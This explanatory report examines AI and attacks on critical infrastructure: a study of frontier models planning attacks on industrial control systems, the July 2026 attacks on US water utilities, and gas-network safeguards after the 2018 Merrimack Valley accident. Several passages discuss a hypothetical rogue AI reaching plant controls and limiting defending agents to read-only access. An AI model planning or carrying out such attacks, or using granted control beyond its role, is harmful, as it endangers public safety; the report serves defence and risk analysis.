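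The manufacturer's response suggests that much of the danger is avoidable. Siemens told Smart Industry that the advisory described no new weaknesses in its controllers and that the attackers were exploiting poor configuration and insecure operation (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*). The agencies mainly advise owners to keep PLCs off the internet, install security updates, restrict who can log in and watch for unusual activity. They add that some owners don't realise their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote connection. NSA (2026) asks owners of every make of PLC to take such precautions, since the attackers are not only interested in Siemens.

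### How well models plan an attack

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study that tested only the planning stage of an attack. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the available actions and an objective. Each model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether that sequence would achieve the objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* (Key4biz) gives the individual results for the frontier models.

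| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. The gap between the top row and the open-weight rows matters because a company can cut off an attacker's access to a commercial model, as OpenAI did after Monterrey, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. It is uncertain how long the gap will last, and the study tested only four open-weight models. Frenos didn't name any of the ten models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or easily tell whether a model scored badly because it couldn't do the task or because it refused to help.

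The percentages measure how consistently a model succeeds. Frenos separately measured coverage, the share of attack paths for which a model found a working plan at least once. A model that tries ten problems four times each and solves each problem exactly once has full coverage, but only 25 per cent of its attempts succeed. An attacker with an accurate simulation of the plant could discard the failures and keep the working plans, but one who had to try each plan on the plant itself would probably set off an alarm before finding one that worked.

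An AI that can produce a workable plan may still be unable to carry out the attack. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos also said that the research did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The researchers had supplied much of what an intruder must normally discover, including initial access to the industrial systems, which the Monterrey attacker never obtained.

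Alarming results could help Frenos sell its main product, which the product directory CyberSecTools describes as a platform that runs simulated attacks on a digital copy of a customer's industrial network. That is a reason to want the tests repeated independently. The scores may also be too low. One of the company's founders told Sabin that the software guiding the models through the tasks was relatively simple and that a better version could have raised the scores.

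### Engineering knowledge and access

The Frenos models were given access, which roughly matches the situation in the argument that attackers are limited by a lack of knowledge about how to break machinery, not by a lack of access. Help Net Security supports this argument with two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, could not cause damage because an error made it delete itself and its programmers had not written a working version of the function meant to do the harm.

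The rarity of physical damage also fits the argument. Waterfall Security Solutions, another security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. But the count may be low for other reasons. Criminals can earn more from stolen data than from a wrecked pump, and states may fear retaliation. If a lack of motive has kept the number down, easier access to engineering knowledge would raise it less than the argument implies, at least for human attackers.

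The Monterrey attack is evidence against this argument. The attacker had a model that could recognise industrial equipment and read its documentation, but could not get past a password. The early version of Mythos Preview also got stuck before it reached the control system. In both cases, the obstacle was access. If a PLC were exposed and had a default password, the obstacle would be knowledge, as the argument predicts. Whether access or knowledge is the obstacle depends on how well the owner has protected the plant.

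An intruder with weeks of access to a network can also learn about the plant it controls, and an AI system might learn the same things faster. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites Dragos's account that attackers in 2025 were already mapping the physical control loops of critical infrastructure from inside the networks. Booz Allen's models began with no engineering documents, built detailed plans from what they found, and identified one device as critical to safety without help.

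The evidence is stronger for some kinds of "engineering knowledge" than for others. Models can recognise important industrial equipment, as they did in Monterrey and in the laboratory. The best can also operate some of it, judging by the robotic arm. There is much less evidence that they can predict how a particular process will become dangerous, or whether the remaining safeguards will stop it. Moving an arm takes far less understanding than predicting what a cooking vessel will do over the next 12 minutes with its relief valve in place. The steps missing from some of Frenos's plans suggest that even the best models have gaps in their knowledge. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports another test in which Claude could help to develop attack strategies against PLCs, though this is not evidence that it can predict what the machinery will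 do.

In the invented food factory example, the number of injuries depends on both the chance of gaining access and the chance of taking control afterwards. When one intrusion could disable both the alarm and the interlock, the example gave about 77 injuries per million attempts. If an AI model raised the chance of control after access from 10 to 100 per cent, the figure would rise to about 770. If the owner then cut the chance of access from 20 to 2 per cent by taking the controllers off the internet and replacing the default passwords, it would fall back to about 77.

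An attacker with better knowledge could do more damage than this calculation allows. Someone who understood the factory would be more likely to notice that the alarm and the interlock shared a network, which would raise the chance of losing both together. The spring in the relief valve would still work. Owners therefore have reason to keep mechanical safeguards, which work regardless of how much the attacker knows.

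### Defensive uses of the same models

An engineer who defends a plant already has the drawings and permission to use them, so a capable model could help a defender with less effort than an attacker. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant and worked much faster than they could have without it. PNNL (2026) explains that the purpose is to help defenders reconstruct newly reported attacks, test improvements against them and then update their defences. Anthropic sells Claude, so its account of the time saved needs outside confirmation.

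Models can also search software for flaws before an attacker does. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes a search of the company's own OT security software that produced many false alarms. One early run made 720 checks that covered only about 40 distinct patterns. Dragos now removes duplicates first, then passes each remaining claim to a checker without the reasoning behind it, because checkers tend to accept persuasive arguments. The checker rejects any claim it is uncertain about, so engineers investigate fewer false alarms but may miss some real flaws.

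Flaws in industrial controls take longer to fix than to find. A model might find one in an afternoon, but the owner may wait weeks for a planned outage to install the update. Sabin notes that many operators also lack staff and money, and that testing an upgrade can itself interrupt service. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw.

Detecting an attack in progress appears to be harder for current models than carrying one out. Security Today (2026) reports a benchmark from the security vendor Simbian in which no model earned a passing score. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but on average it found only 46 per cent of the evidence for each type of attacker activity (range 25 to 63 per cent). An attacking model can check whether it has gained control of a computer, while a defending model has to search incomplete records for an unknown number of malicious events. Simbian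 did not test industrial networks, which may be easier to monitor because control loops repeat the same exchanges. The US agencies recommend recording this normal pattern and raising an alert when traffic departs from it.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which AI defenders monitor the network, strengthen it and respond while an AI attacker is at work. On ranges without such defenders, attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. Better underlying models would help both sides, but the benefits might not cancel out in practice, because an attacker needs one good model and every small waterworks would need its own defender.

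A defending agent is also a risk if it can open valves or change a PLC's settings, because it already has the access and control that a rogue AI would otherwise have to gain. An owner can avoid this by sending the agent the plant's data through a one-way gateway. The agent could then warn an operator about rising pressure, but the operator would have to close the valve.

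## Water supply

Water usually takes hours or days to travel from a treatment plant to a kitchen tap, which gives staff time to correct a false command before anyone drinks the affected water. In July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at dozens of American waterworks. Officials reported no injuries, and nobody has publicly attributed the attacks to an AI system. But the attackers needed little skill to reach the equipment that a rogue AI would have to reach.

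### Safeguards between the plant and the tap

In a typical small town, a pump lifts well water into a treatment plant, where filters remove particles and dosing pumps add small amounts of chemicals, mainly to kill germs. Other pumps push the treated water into the mains and up into a tower, where its weight keeps the pipes under pressure even when the pumps are off. PLCs run much of this equipment, and staff can often adjust a valve or the disinfectant dose remotely, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026).

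Some safeguards are part of the equipment itself. A dosing pump can't add more than its size allows, whatever command it receives, so engineers can limit a possible overdose by fitting a small pump. Joshua Corman, who runs a nonprofit that helps utilities prepare for cyberattacks, recommends two similar safeguards. One is a valve that mechanically prevents sudden changes of pressure, which could burst a pipe. The other is a time-delay device that can only be controlled on site, which stops an intruder from wearing out a pump by switching it on and off rapidly.

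Storage tanks protect people by delaying delivery. If a tank holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 25 cubic metres an hour, water spends an average of 24 hours in it. An operator who finds a fault within that time may be able to close the outlet and flush the tank. However, water mixes unevenly, so some leaves sooner. Some homes may also draw from the main before the water reaches the tank, which gives operators less time to respond.

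Instruments in the plant measure water quality, and staff also take samples by hand to test at a bench or send to a laboratory. Hand sampling is the more independent check because the results don't pass through the control network. An intruder who controls a PLC might falsify the readings on the operator's screen but couldn't alter the water in a hand sample.

An operator who gets a bad result can stop the pumps, close off a tank or flush the pipes. If unsafe water may already have left the plant, the utility warns the public. A boil-water notice deals with germs, but boiling doesn't remove most chemicals, so a dosing fault would call for a notice not to drink the water. Either notice protects only people who see it before they drink, so it is a poor substitute for the earlier safeguards.

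### Unsafe water and lost pressure

An attack on a waterworks could hurt people by making the water unsafe or by cutting off the supply. There is much better evidence for loss of supply than for poisoning, though poisoning is the more frightening possibility. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued on 30 July, lists loss of pressure and flooding as the operational effects that utilities had reported.

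The safeguards explain much of this difference. A false dosing command hurts someone only if the pump's limits, the stored water, the quality tests and the operator all fail to prevent harm, and most of these have hours to work. An attacker can interrupt the supply just by stopping a pump. Fail-safe design helps less here because stopping is not the safe state for such a pump. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that operators such as Chris Hughes, one of two who run the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, think remote poisoning might be difficult. But after talking to security experts, Hughes could imagine an intruder bursting a pipe.

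A loss of pressure can also make the water unsafe. Water normally leaks out through cracks and loose joints in the mains, but when the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. Control room operators cannot see whether this has happened, and a laboratory usually needs about a day to grow any bacteria in a sample. Utilities therefore tell people to boil their water before test results are available.

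WSB Radio's *Clayton County Water Authority investigating possible cyber threat after water disruption* reports that water pressure fell in part of Clayton County, Georgia, on 27 July and that the authority issued a precautionary boil-water notice. The notice reflected the low pressure and is not evidence of contamination. The authority restored service within hours and lifted the notice after tests found that the water met safety standards. It says that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the disruption, but a link to an attack is still unproven.

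A water outage becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. A few hours without water is mostly an inconvenience, but a burst main or a ruined pump takes longer to replace. Corman ran an exercise at Dartmouth College that simulated a loss of water in the area around Hanover and Lebanon, New Hampshire. Malcolm Schongalla, an emergency physician who took part, explains that a hospital needs water to sterilise instruments, fight fires and control the building's temperature. Without it, staff might have to turn away emergency patients and postpone operations. An outage would injure people through delayed care and poor hygiene, and these injuries would be much harder to trace to an attack than a poisoning would be.

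### The Minnesota attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Most cases involved programmable logic controllers or other equipment for remote monitoring and control. FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that the state counted a system as "impacted" when investigators found malicious activity, even if water service continued. There were far fewer outages.

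The clearest physical effect was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. On Monday, public works staff noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant, according to WTOP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). For a time, the city could supply only the water already in the tower. Within about 90 minutes, staff had disconnected the affected system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The mayor said no resident lost service.

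Braham's tower typically holds enough drinking water for about two days. By the timing rule, the staff could have missed the fault for roughly 46 hours and still had time for the hour-and-a-half restart before the tower ran dry. The real margin would be smaller, because pressure falls as a tower drains and firefighters may need the water. The staff noticed the fault before they received an automatic alert. City officials took this as a sign that the pump had been off only briefly, but it does not show how long the fault would have gone unnoticed at a plant with nobody nearby.

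Early accounts understated the effect on residents. Braham asked its residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours on the Monday, but ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported on 28 July that no city had asked people to change how they used water.

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people near Minneapolis, restored communications with its water equipment by Tuesday afternoon. Crews kept the system running in the meantime, and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality. South St. Paul also switched to manual operation without interrupting service. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* adds that Maple Plain relied on manual procedures too, and that officials in all four cities said the drinking water remained safe. The attackers had gained enough control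 to stop equipment, but stored water and people who could work the pumps by hand kept the stoppage from injuring anyone.

### The spread to other states

Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, all of which were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall attacks affecting operations at so many targets at once, and that he also knew of victims outside the water sector.

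In late August, SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gave a fuller count. It reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states during July. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the known targets were roughly one in 1,500. The risk is higher than that ratio suggests for utilities whose controllers are open to the internet, because the attackers targeted those.

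CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that this activity led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. It later said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is consistent with the earlier report only if "significant" means widespread or lasting. A treatment plant stopped in Braham, so SecureWorld's description of the attacks as largely reconnaissance and attempts to gain access is too mild for that case.

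According to the FBI and EPA alert, the attackers mostly locked staff out of their controllers, which staff soon notice. But at least one organisation found that someone had modified the programs on its controllers, with discrepancies at several sites. This is more troubling than the outages because a changed program could keep running after staff regain access. The agencies therefore advise utilities to compare each program with a known good copy and to check that a backup is clean before restoring it.

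### What is known of the attacker

US officials suspect that hackers linked to Iran carried out the attacks in Minnesota, but they have published no proof. The United States has been in conflict with Iran since early 2026. The conflict had already led to a joint advisory in April about Iranian-affiliated attacks on water systems (EPA, 2026), which the agencies updated four days before the Minnesota attacks began.

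The public evidence about who attacked the Minnesota water utilities is mostly circumstantial. *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (Help Net Security) reports that the security company Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that has often broken into small water utilities. An imitator could copy that pattern, and CBS News reports that investigators considered whether someone had posed as Iranian to inflame the conflict. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry that mentions Iran but gives no direct evidence that Iran was involved in Minnesota. In August, McLaughlin reported that an unnamed cybersecurity expert had told her intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although the government had still not officially named a culprit.

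Later statements have added little and don't settle who stopped the pumps in Braham. By September, New Hampshire Bulletin was describing the government's attribution to Iran as tentative. FOX 9's *FBI oversight hearing* reports that FBI director Kash Patel emphasised at a Senate hearing that the victims had been using 25-year-old equipment. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress more generally that Iranian government hackers and their sympathisers were increasingly targeting water and other sectors, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. Mullin called the damage from past Iranian attacks on industrial sites localised and minimal but warned that poor security could have devastating consequences, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*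 (2026).

Minnesota's investigators found similarities in the timing and technology of the incidents but did not establish that one attacker was behind all of them. If a rogue AI ran a similar campaign, utilities would probably have to restore their pumps long before anyone could identify the attacker.

### Oldsmar, Florida

The best-known report of attempted poisoning comes from Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. On 8 February 2021, county sheriff Bob Gualtieri told reporters that an intruder had taken over an operator's computer at the treatment plant three days earlier and had supposedly used remote-access software to raise the setting for a caustic treatment chemical to a dangerous level. The operator saw the cursor moving and put the setting back at once. Gualtieri said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach homes, and other checks would have caught the change before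 then.

On this account, the operator had at least a day to respond and did so within minutes. Nobody had to rely on the stored water or the later checks, so the incident did not test them.

In 2023, Al Braithwaite, who was city manager when the incident happened, called it a non-event. He said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access, and that the operator credited with stopping the attack had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI was more cautious and said only that investigators had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident.

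Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence that an intruder can poison a town remotely. It is better evidence of a gap in the plant's safeguards, because the control software apparently accepted a dangerous setting. If Braithwaite is right, someone entered that setting by accident. A physical limit on the dosing equipment would protect people regardless of who sent the command or why.

### Why small utilities are the weak point

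CISA says the attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, but small ones have the fewest staff and the least money for defence. PhillyVoice's *Utility executives and cybersecurity experts warn Pa. lawmakers of growing threats* (2026) quotes a representative of nearly 700 municipal water authorities in Pennsylvania, who says cybersecurity competes with pipes and pumps for limited funds. Even a utility with money can't always fix old controllers quickly, because the manufacturer has to certify each update, and some equipment has no update available.

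In September 2024, criminals locked the computers of Arkansas City, Kansas, and demanded a ransom. The city manager recalled that the SCADA screen went black and that the city could not immediately control its system "in any way", according to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026). The staff disconnected the plant and ran it by hand, and the water was never affected. Matt Metzinger, the only person on the city's IT team, later found that the intruders had been inside for three or four days. They were after customers' personal data. The city spent $165,000 on investigators, lawyers and replacement equipment, not counting overtime.

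In an enforcement alert of May 2024, EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic legal requirements, for example because their risk assessments or emergency plans were incomplete. Some still used default passwords. The requirements cover only systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so a city the size of Braham falls outside them. In November 2024, EPA's inspector general published the results of an external scan of 1,062 larger systems. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together supplied about 27 million people. Large utilities therefore have problems too, although they are more likely to have specialists who can fix them. Both figures predate the July attacks, which prompted at least some owners to take their controllers off the internet.

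Small utilities also tend to rely on outside contractors. CISA warns that these contractors' cellular modems may be missing from the utility's records and from routine security scans. The FBI and EPA found that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. One weakness can therefore expose many towns at once, much as a shared network can disable several safeguards in one factory.

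A simultaneous attack would also overload repair crews. Suppose one contractor serves 30 towns, each with two days of water in its tower, and has one technician who needs two hours at each. Even if the technician worked without sleep and travelled instantly, the repairs would take 60 hours, and six towns would run out of water before their repairs were finished. These numbers are invented, but a town is safer if its own operator can start the pump by hand instead of waiting for a technician.

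### Which measures help most

The cheapest measures would probably have prevented most of the trouble in July. According to McLaughlin, the attackers appeared to choose devices that were open to the internet without further protection, such as those that still had default passwords. Owners can put remote access behind a secure gateway, replace default passwords and look for forgotten modems. These ordinary precautions can be effective against an attacker who uses AI, as passwords were at the Monterrey utility.

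The next priority is the ability to run the plant by hand, because it still helps after an intruder has got in. The FBI and EPA list it among the factors that decided how badly each victim was affected, and they urge utilities to practise manual operation. CISA and its foreign partners gave similar advice in their 28 July guidance on isolating vital systems. But automation has left fewer staff to do this work. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, has less than half the staff it would need to run offline, according to its superintendent, Jackson Keane. A plant like that might manage for a weekend by calling in everyone it has, but a month would be much harder. Keane thinks water systems may eventually have to disconnect completely to be safe, at a huge cost. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has never connected his wastewater system to the internet.

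Mechanical limits deserve more emphasis than they usually get in advice about passwords and networks. Corman says they can cost less than cybersecurity, and they don't need a specialist to keep them up to date. But they do little for a town whose pump has stopped, so they complement manual operation but can't replace it.

Small utilities will need outside help with much of this. John Boisvert, who heads Pennichuck Water in Nashua, New Hampshire, values the advice his company gets from CISA and worries that federal cuts have reduced the help available. Project Franklin, a pilot scheme, sends volunteer security experts to rural waterworks, but one of its leaders says charity can't pay for it forever. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) wants nationwide minimum requirements that take account of each system's size and risk. The Pennsylvania authorities ask that any new requirements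 come with funding, which seems reasonable because a utility with two employees may not have time to meet them without more help.

Project Franklin's organisers are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding the work. Such an agent could monitor a plant that can't afford a night shift, though it would be safer if it could only wake an operator and not control the pumps.

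## Gas and heating in homes

A dangerous rise in gas pressure can reach thousands of homes within minutes, while unsafe water usually takes hours to reach a tap. The most important protections for a household are therefore mechanical. A 2018 construction accident in Massachusetts provides the best evidence of what happens when they are missing. Heating can also fail without a fire or explosion, as it did in January 2024 when attackers shut down part of the district heating in Lviv, Ukraine.

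### How gas reaches a home

Gas usually approaches a town at high pressure, and a pressure regulator reduces it to a pressure low enough for a cooker or boiler to burn it safely. A simple regulator works without a computer. A spring pushes a valve open, while gas on the outlet side presses on a flexible disc that pushes the valve closed. When someone lights a stove, the outlet pressure drops and the spring opens the valve a little further. When the stove goes off, the pressure rises and closes the valve.

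*Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the report on the Massachusetts accident by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes two ways to arrange the regulators. In a high-pressure system, every home has its own regulator, with a built-in device against excess pressure if it fails. New service pipes there generally also have an excess flow valve, which limits the escape of gas if someone breaks the pipe between the street and the meter. In a low-pressure system, the gas in the street is already at the pressure the appliances use, and a few regulator stations serve a whole district. A fault at one station can then affect every customer, which NTSB calls an inherent weakness of the design.

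Engineers can add either a relief valve or a shut-off valve that closes at high pressure and stays closed until a technician resets it. Other safeguards work inside the home.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure regulator at the home | Too much pressure in the home's pipes | A spring and the gas pressure |
| Relief or shut-off valve | A regulator that has failed | A spring and the gas pressure |
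| Flame-failure cut-off | Unburnt gas from a burner that has gone out | Heat from the flame, or the boiler's own electronics |
| Added odour | A leak | A person who is awake and can smell it |
| Ventilation | A build-up of gas or fumes, or too little air for the flame | Clear vents and a clear flue |
| Carbon monoxide alarm | Poisonous fumes from poor combustion | A battery or mains electricity |

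All six can work without a network. In many cookers, the flame-failure cut-off is a small metal probe that sits in the flame. The heat produces a weak electric current that holds the gas valve open, so when the flame dies, the current stops and a spring closes the valve. Boilers often detect the flame electronically, but that circuit is inside the boiler and doesn't need the internet. Even if a voice assistant can switch a boiler on, flame safety still depends on the boiler's own cut-offs.

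Natural gas has almost no smell, so suppliers add a strong odour. US rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell can notice the gas at one-fifth of the lowest concentration that could burn. That leaves time to open a window and go outside, provided someone is at home and awake. The odour doesn't warn of carbon monoxide, which is odourless and forms when gas burns with too little air. Many modern boilers avoid this problem by drawing air from outdoors and sending the fumes back out through a sealed flue. If the flue or the air supply fails, a carbon monoxide alarm can warn people in the home, but it doesn't detect unburnt gas.

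These safeguards deal well with a faulty appliance in one kitchen, but less well with gas that arrives from the street at too high a pressure. A flame-failure cut-off closes when the flame goes out, but it stays open if the flame grows to several times its proper size, because the probe is still hot.

### The Merrimack Valley accident

In September 2018, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main in Lawrence with a plastic one. The surrounding low-pressure system had 14 regulator stations. Each station had two regulators in a row, one to control the pressure and one as a backup. Both measured the pressure in the main through narrow pipes called sensing lines.

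At one station, both regulators' sensing lines were still connected to the old main. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September, a crew working half a mile away followed its instructions and took the old main out of service. As the pressure in the old main fell, both regulators opened, as they would to meet heavy demand for gas. Because the pressure they were measuring never recovered, they opened fully and let high-pressure gas into pipes that led straight to people's appliances.

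The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover. Gas appliances started most of the fires, and explosions destroyed several homes. The disaster killed one person, an 18-year-old who was sitting in a vehicle when a house exploded and its chimney fell on him. ITS (2026), a training company for the gas industry, identifies him as Leonel Rondon. Twenty-two people went to hospital, including three firefighters, and seven other firefighters had minor injuries. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave.

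The cause was poor construction planning, and no hacker was involved. The NTSB blamed the company's "weak engineering management" and added that the system lacked adequate protection against excess pressure. Nobody had prepared a work plan for moving the sensing lines, even though a construction leader had mentioned the need for it in a 2016 email. The department that maintained the regulators did not take part in the project's reviews. When investigators later tested the two regulators, both worked as designed.

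The accident is nevertheless good evidence about attacks, because it shows what excess pressure does once it reaches homes. It was a common-cause failure, since one mistake misled both the main regulator and its backup. The system was also not fail-safe, because the equipment moved towards its most dangerous state when it lost the true pressure reading.

The NTSB had investigated seven earlier accidents between 1969 and 1992 in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes. Workers' errors caused some, and damaged equipment caused others, including one in which a broken water main flooded the equipment. An accident in El Paso in 1977 was nearly identical to the one in Lawrence. Only the last accident, in Chicago, was fatal, killing four people. Excess pressure across a district is therefore very dangerous but doesn't usually cause mass deaths, partly because many appliances stay intact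 and many people get out.

### Why the response came too late

Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, monitored the pressure from a centre in Ohio. The times below come mostly from the NTSB. CBS News' *Timeline Of Warning Signs, Destruction, & Emergency Action* identifies the 4:11 call as the first.

| Time | Minutes after the rise began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | 0 | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure |
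| 4:04 and 4:05 p.m. | 7 and 8 | Two high-pressure alarms sound |
| 4:06 p.m. | 9 | The controller in Ohio telephones a local technician |
| 4:11 p.m. | 14 | First emergency call |
| About 4:30 p.m. | 33 | A technician shuts the failed regulators |
| 7:24 p.m. | 207 | Columbia Gas reports the critical valves closed |

Nobody recorded exactly when the first injury happened, so the first emergency call is the best available estimate of when the response window ended, which makes the window about 14 minutes long. The response took 33 minutes: 7 to detect the problem and 26 to shut the regulators. Even if the alarm had sounded immediately, the technicians would have finished about 12 minutes too late.

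The controller called within two minutes of the first alarm. But the system in Ohio could only monitor the pressure, not move a valve, so a technician had to drive out and find the right station among 14. The loud noise of the gas helped the technician find it. The crew at the construction site had seen the pressure rise on their gauge, but the open regulators were half a mile away.

If an intruder had caused the same fault and also hidden the alarms, emergency calls would still have revealed the problem at minute 14. If stopping the gas had then taken the same 26 minutes, the total would have been 40 minutes, only seven more than it actually took. False readings can hide a slow fault for a long time, but not one that sets dozens of houses on fire. A faster alarm would have helped much less than a valve that closed automatically.

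Closing valves remotely would have been quicker than driving across Lawrence to reach them. If the controller had been able to close the right valve at 4:06, the supply of high-pressure gas would have stopped at minute 9, although the excess already in the pipes could still have started fires. But an intruder could use the same remote connection to control the valves. The Ohio centre had no control over the valves, so a hacker who took over its screens could not have moved them either. An automatic mechanical shut-off avoids this trade-off between speed and security because it can respond to the pressure within seconds and accepts no remote commands.

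Making the network completely safe took much longer than closing the regulators. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Incident Report* (2022), the company believed at 7:24 p.m. that it had isolated the system, but at 10:18 p.m. a reading at a house in Lawrence showed that gas was still present. Technicians eventually found a partly open valve at another station and closed it. They confirmed the shutdown at 6:27 the next morning, 14 and a half hours after the pressure first rose. Relying only on the first report of closed valves would therefore lead to too optimistic an estimate of how quickly a utility can make a gas network safe.

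Shutting off the electricity, a possible source of sparks, was slow too. Columbia Gas first asked the electricity company to cut power to the area at about 5:20 p.m. According to CBS News, the power went off at 7:05 p.m., after firefighters had put out the last fires.

### What changed afterwards

The Merrimack Valley now has a high-pressure gas system with a regulator at each home, so one faulty regulator no longer threatens a whole district. NiSource also mapped the sensing lines at all its low-pressure stations and began installing automatic pressure-control equipment on every low-pressure system it owned.

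Within four months, Massachusetts passed a law requiring a licensed engineer to approve risky gas work. The Department of Public Utilities hired 15 more engineers to inspect gas companies. It also approved a settlement under which Columbia Gas paid $56 million and sold its Massachusetts business.

National reform has been slower. NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, to require protection that no single error or equipment failure can defeat. Congress passed the Leonel Rondon Pipeline Safety Act in 2020, and PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) proposed rules to carry it out. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026) reports that PHMSA's advisory committee supported the main proposals, with conditions, on 28 May 2026. Those proposals include a second layer of overpressure protection at new or altered stations and a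 qualified person to watch the pressure during risky construction. In September 2026, eight years after the accident, ITS was still advising companies on what to expect in the final rule.

According to Speicher, PHMSA is considering a change to the proposal that would let operators of older low-pressure lines choose between remote monitoring and mechanical pressure devices. These options don't offer the same protection. Columbia Gas already had remote monitoring in 2018, and it produced a prompt alarm and a telephone call. A mechanical device that limits the pressure could have protected the homes before the technician set out. It would also work if an intruder had falsified the monitoring data.

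### What a smart gas meter can do

A smart gas meter measures how much gas a home uses and sends the figure to the energy supplier. In Britain, domestic smart gas meters also contain a valve. The government commissioned the consultancy Gemserv (2010) to study remote disconnection and reconnection, including their safety, before making its final decision on the function.

An early draft of the British rules, the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Smart Metering Equipment Technical Specifications* (2012), lists the parts a smart gas meter must have. They include the meter itself, the domestic valve, a clock, a data store and connections for communication, but not a pressure regulator. British homes normally have a separate mechanical regulator beside the meter, and the meter's electronics don't control it.

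On a prepayment plan, the meter closes the valve and cuts off the home's gas when the customer's credit runs out, though the supplier can set periods, such as nights, when this must not happen. The supplier can also configure the meter to close the valve if the meter loses power. It isn't obvious whether this is the safer setting, because a closed valve prevents an uncontrolled flow of gas but also leaves a family without heating in winter.

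The meter checks that each command comes from a trusted source and was meant for that meter before carrying it out. It discards any command that fails either check and records the event.

Turning gas back on is more dangerous than turning it off. If someone was cooking when the valve closed, the burner's tap may still be open, and an old cooker without a flame-failure cut-off would release unlit gas when the supply returned. The current specifications, the Smart Energy Code Company's *Smart Metering Equipment Technical Specifications 2 (SMETS2)*, therefore include a separate function that "arms" the supply. A supplier can do this remotely, but a person in the home must then turn the gas back on, which gives them a chance to check the appliances first. These supply-control requirements apply only to domestic gas meters.

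Manufacturers must also have each model certified. The SEC Security Sub-Committee's *Gas Smart Metering Equipment* (2015) sets out what an evaluator checks. A certified meter must verify that its software is genuine, keep security records that nobody can secretly edit, restart safely after a fault, and detect attempts to open its case. Certificates expire, so manufacturers must have their models recertified. The certificate covers only the meter; energy suppliers and the central communications company have separate security duties.

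### The claim that hacked meters explode

Little in the design of British domestic gas meters supports the occasional claim that a hacker could make one explode. A gas explosion needs gas and air mixed in certain proportions, and then a spark or flame. The meter's valve can stop the gas or let it through at the pressure set by a separate regulator. It can't raise the pressure, as the regulators in Lawrence did, and closing it reduces the amount of gas in the home.

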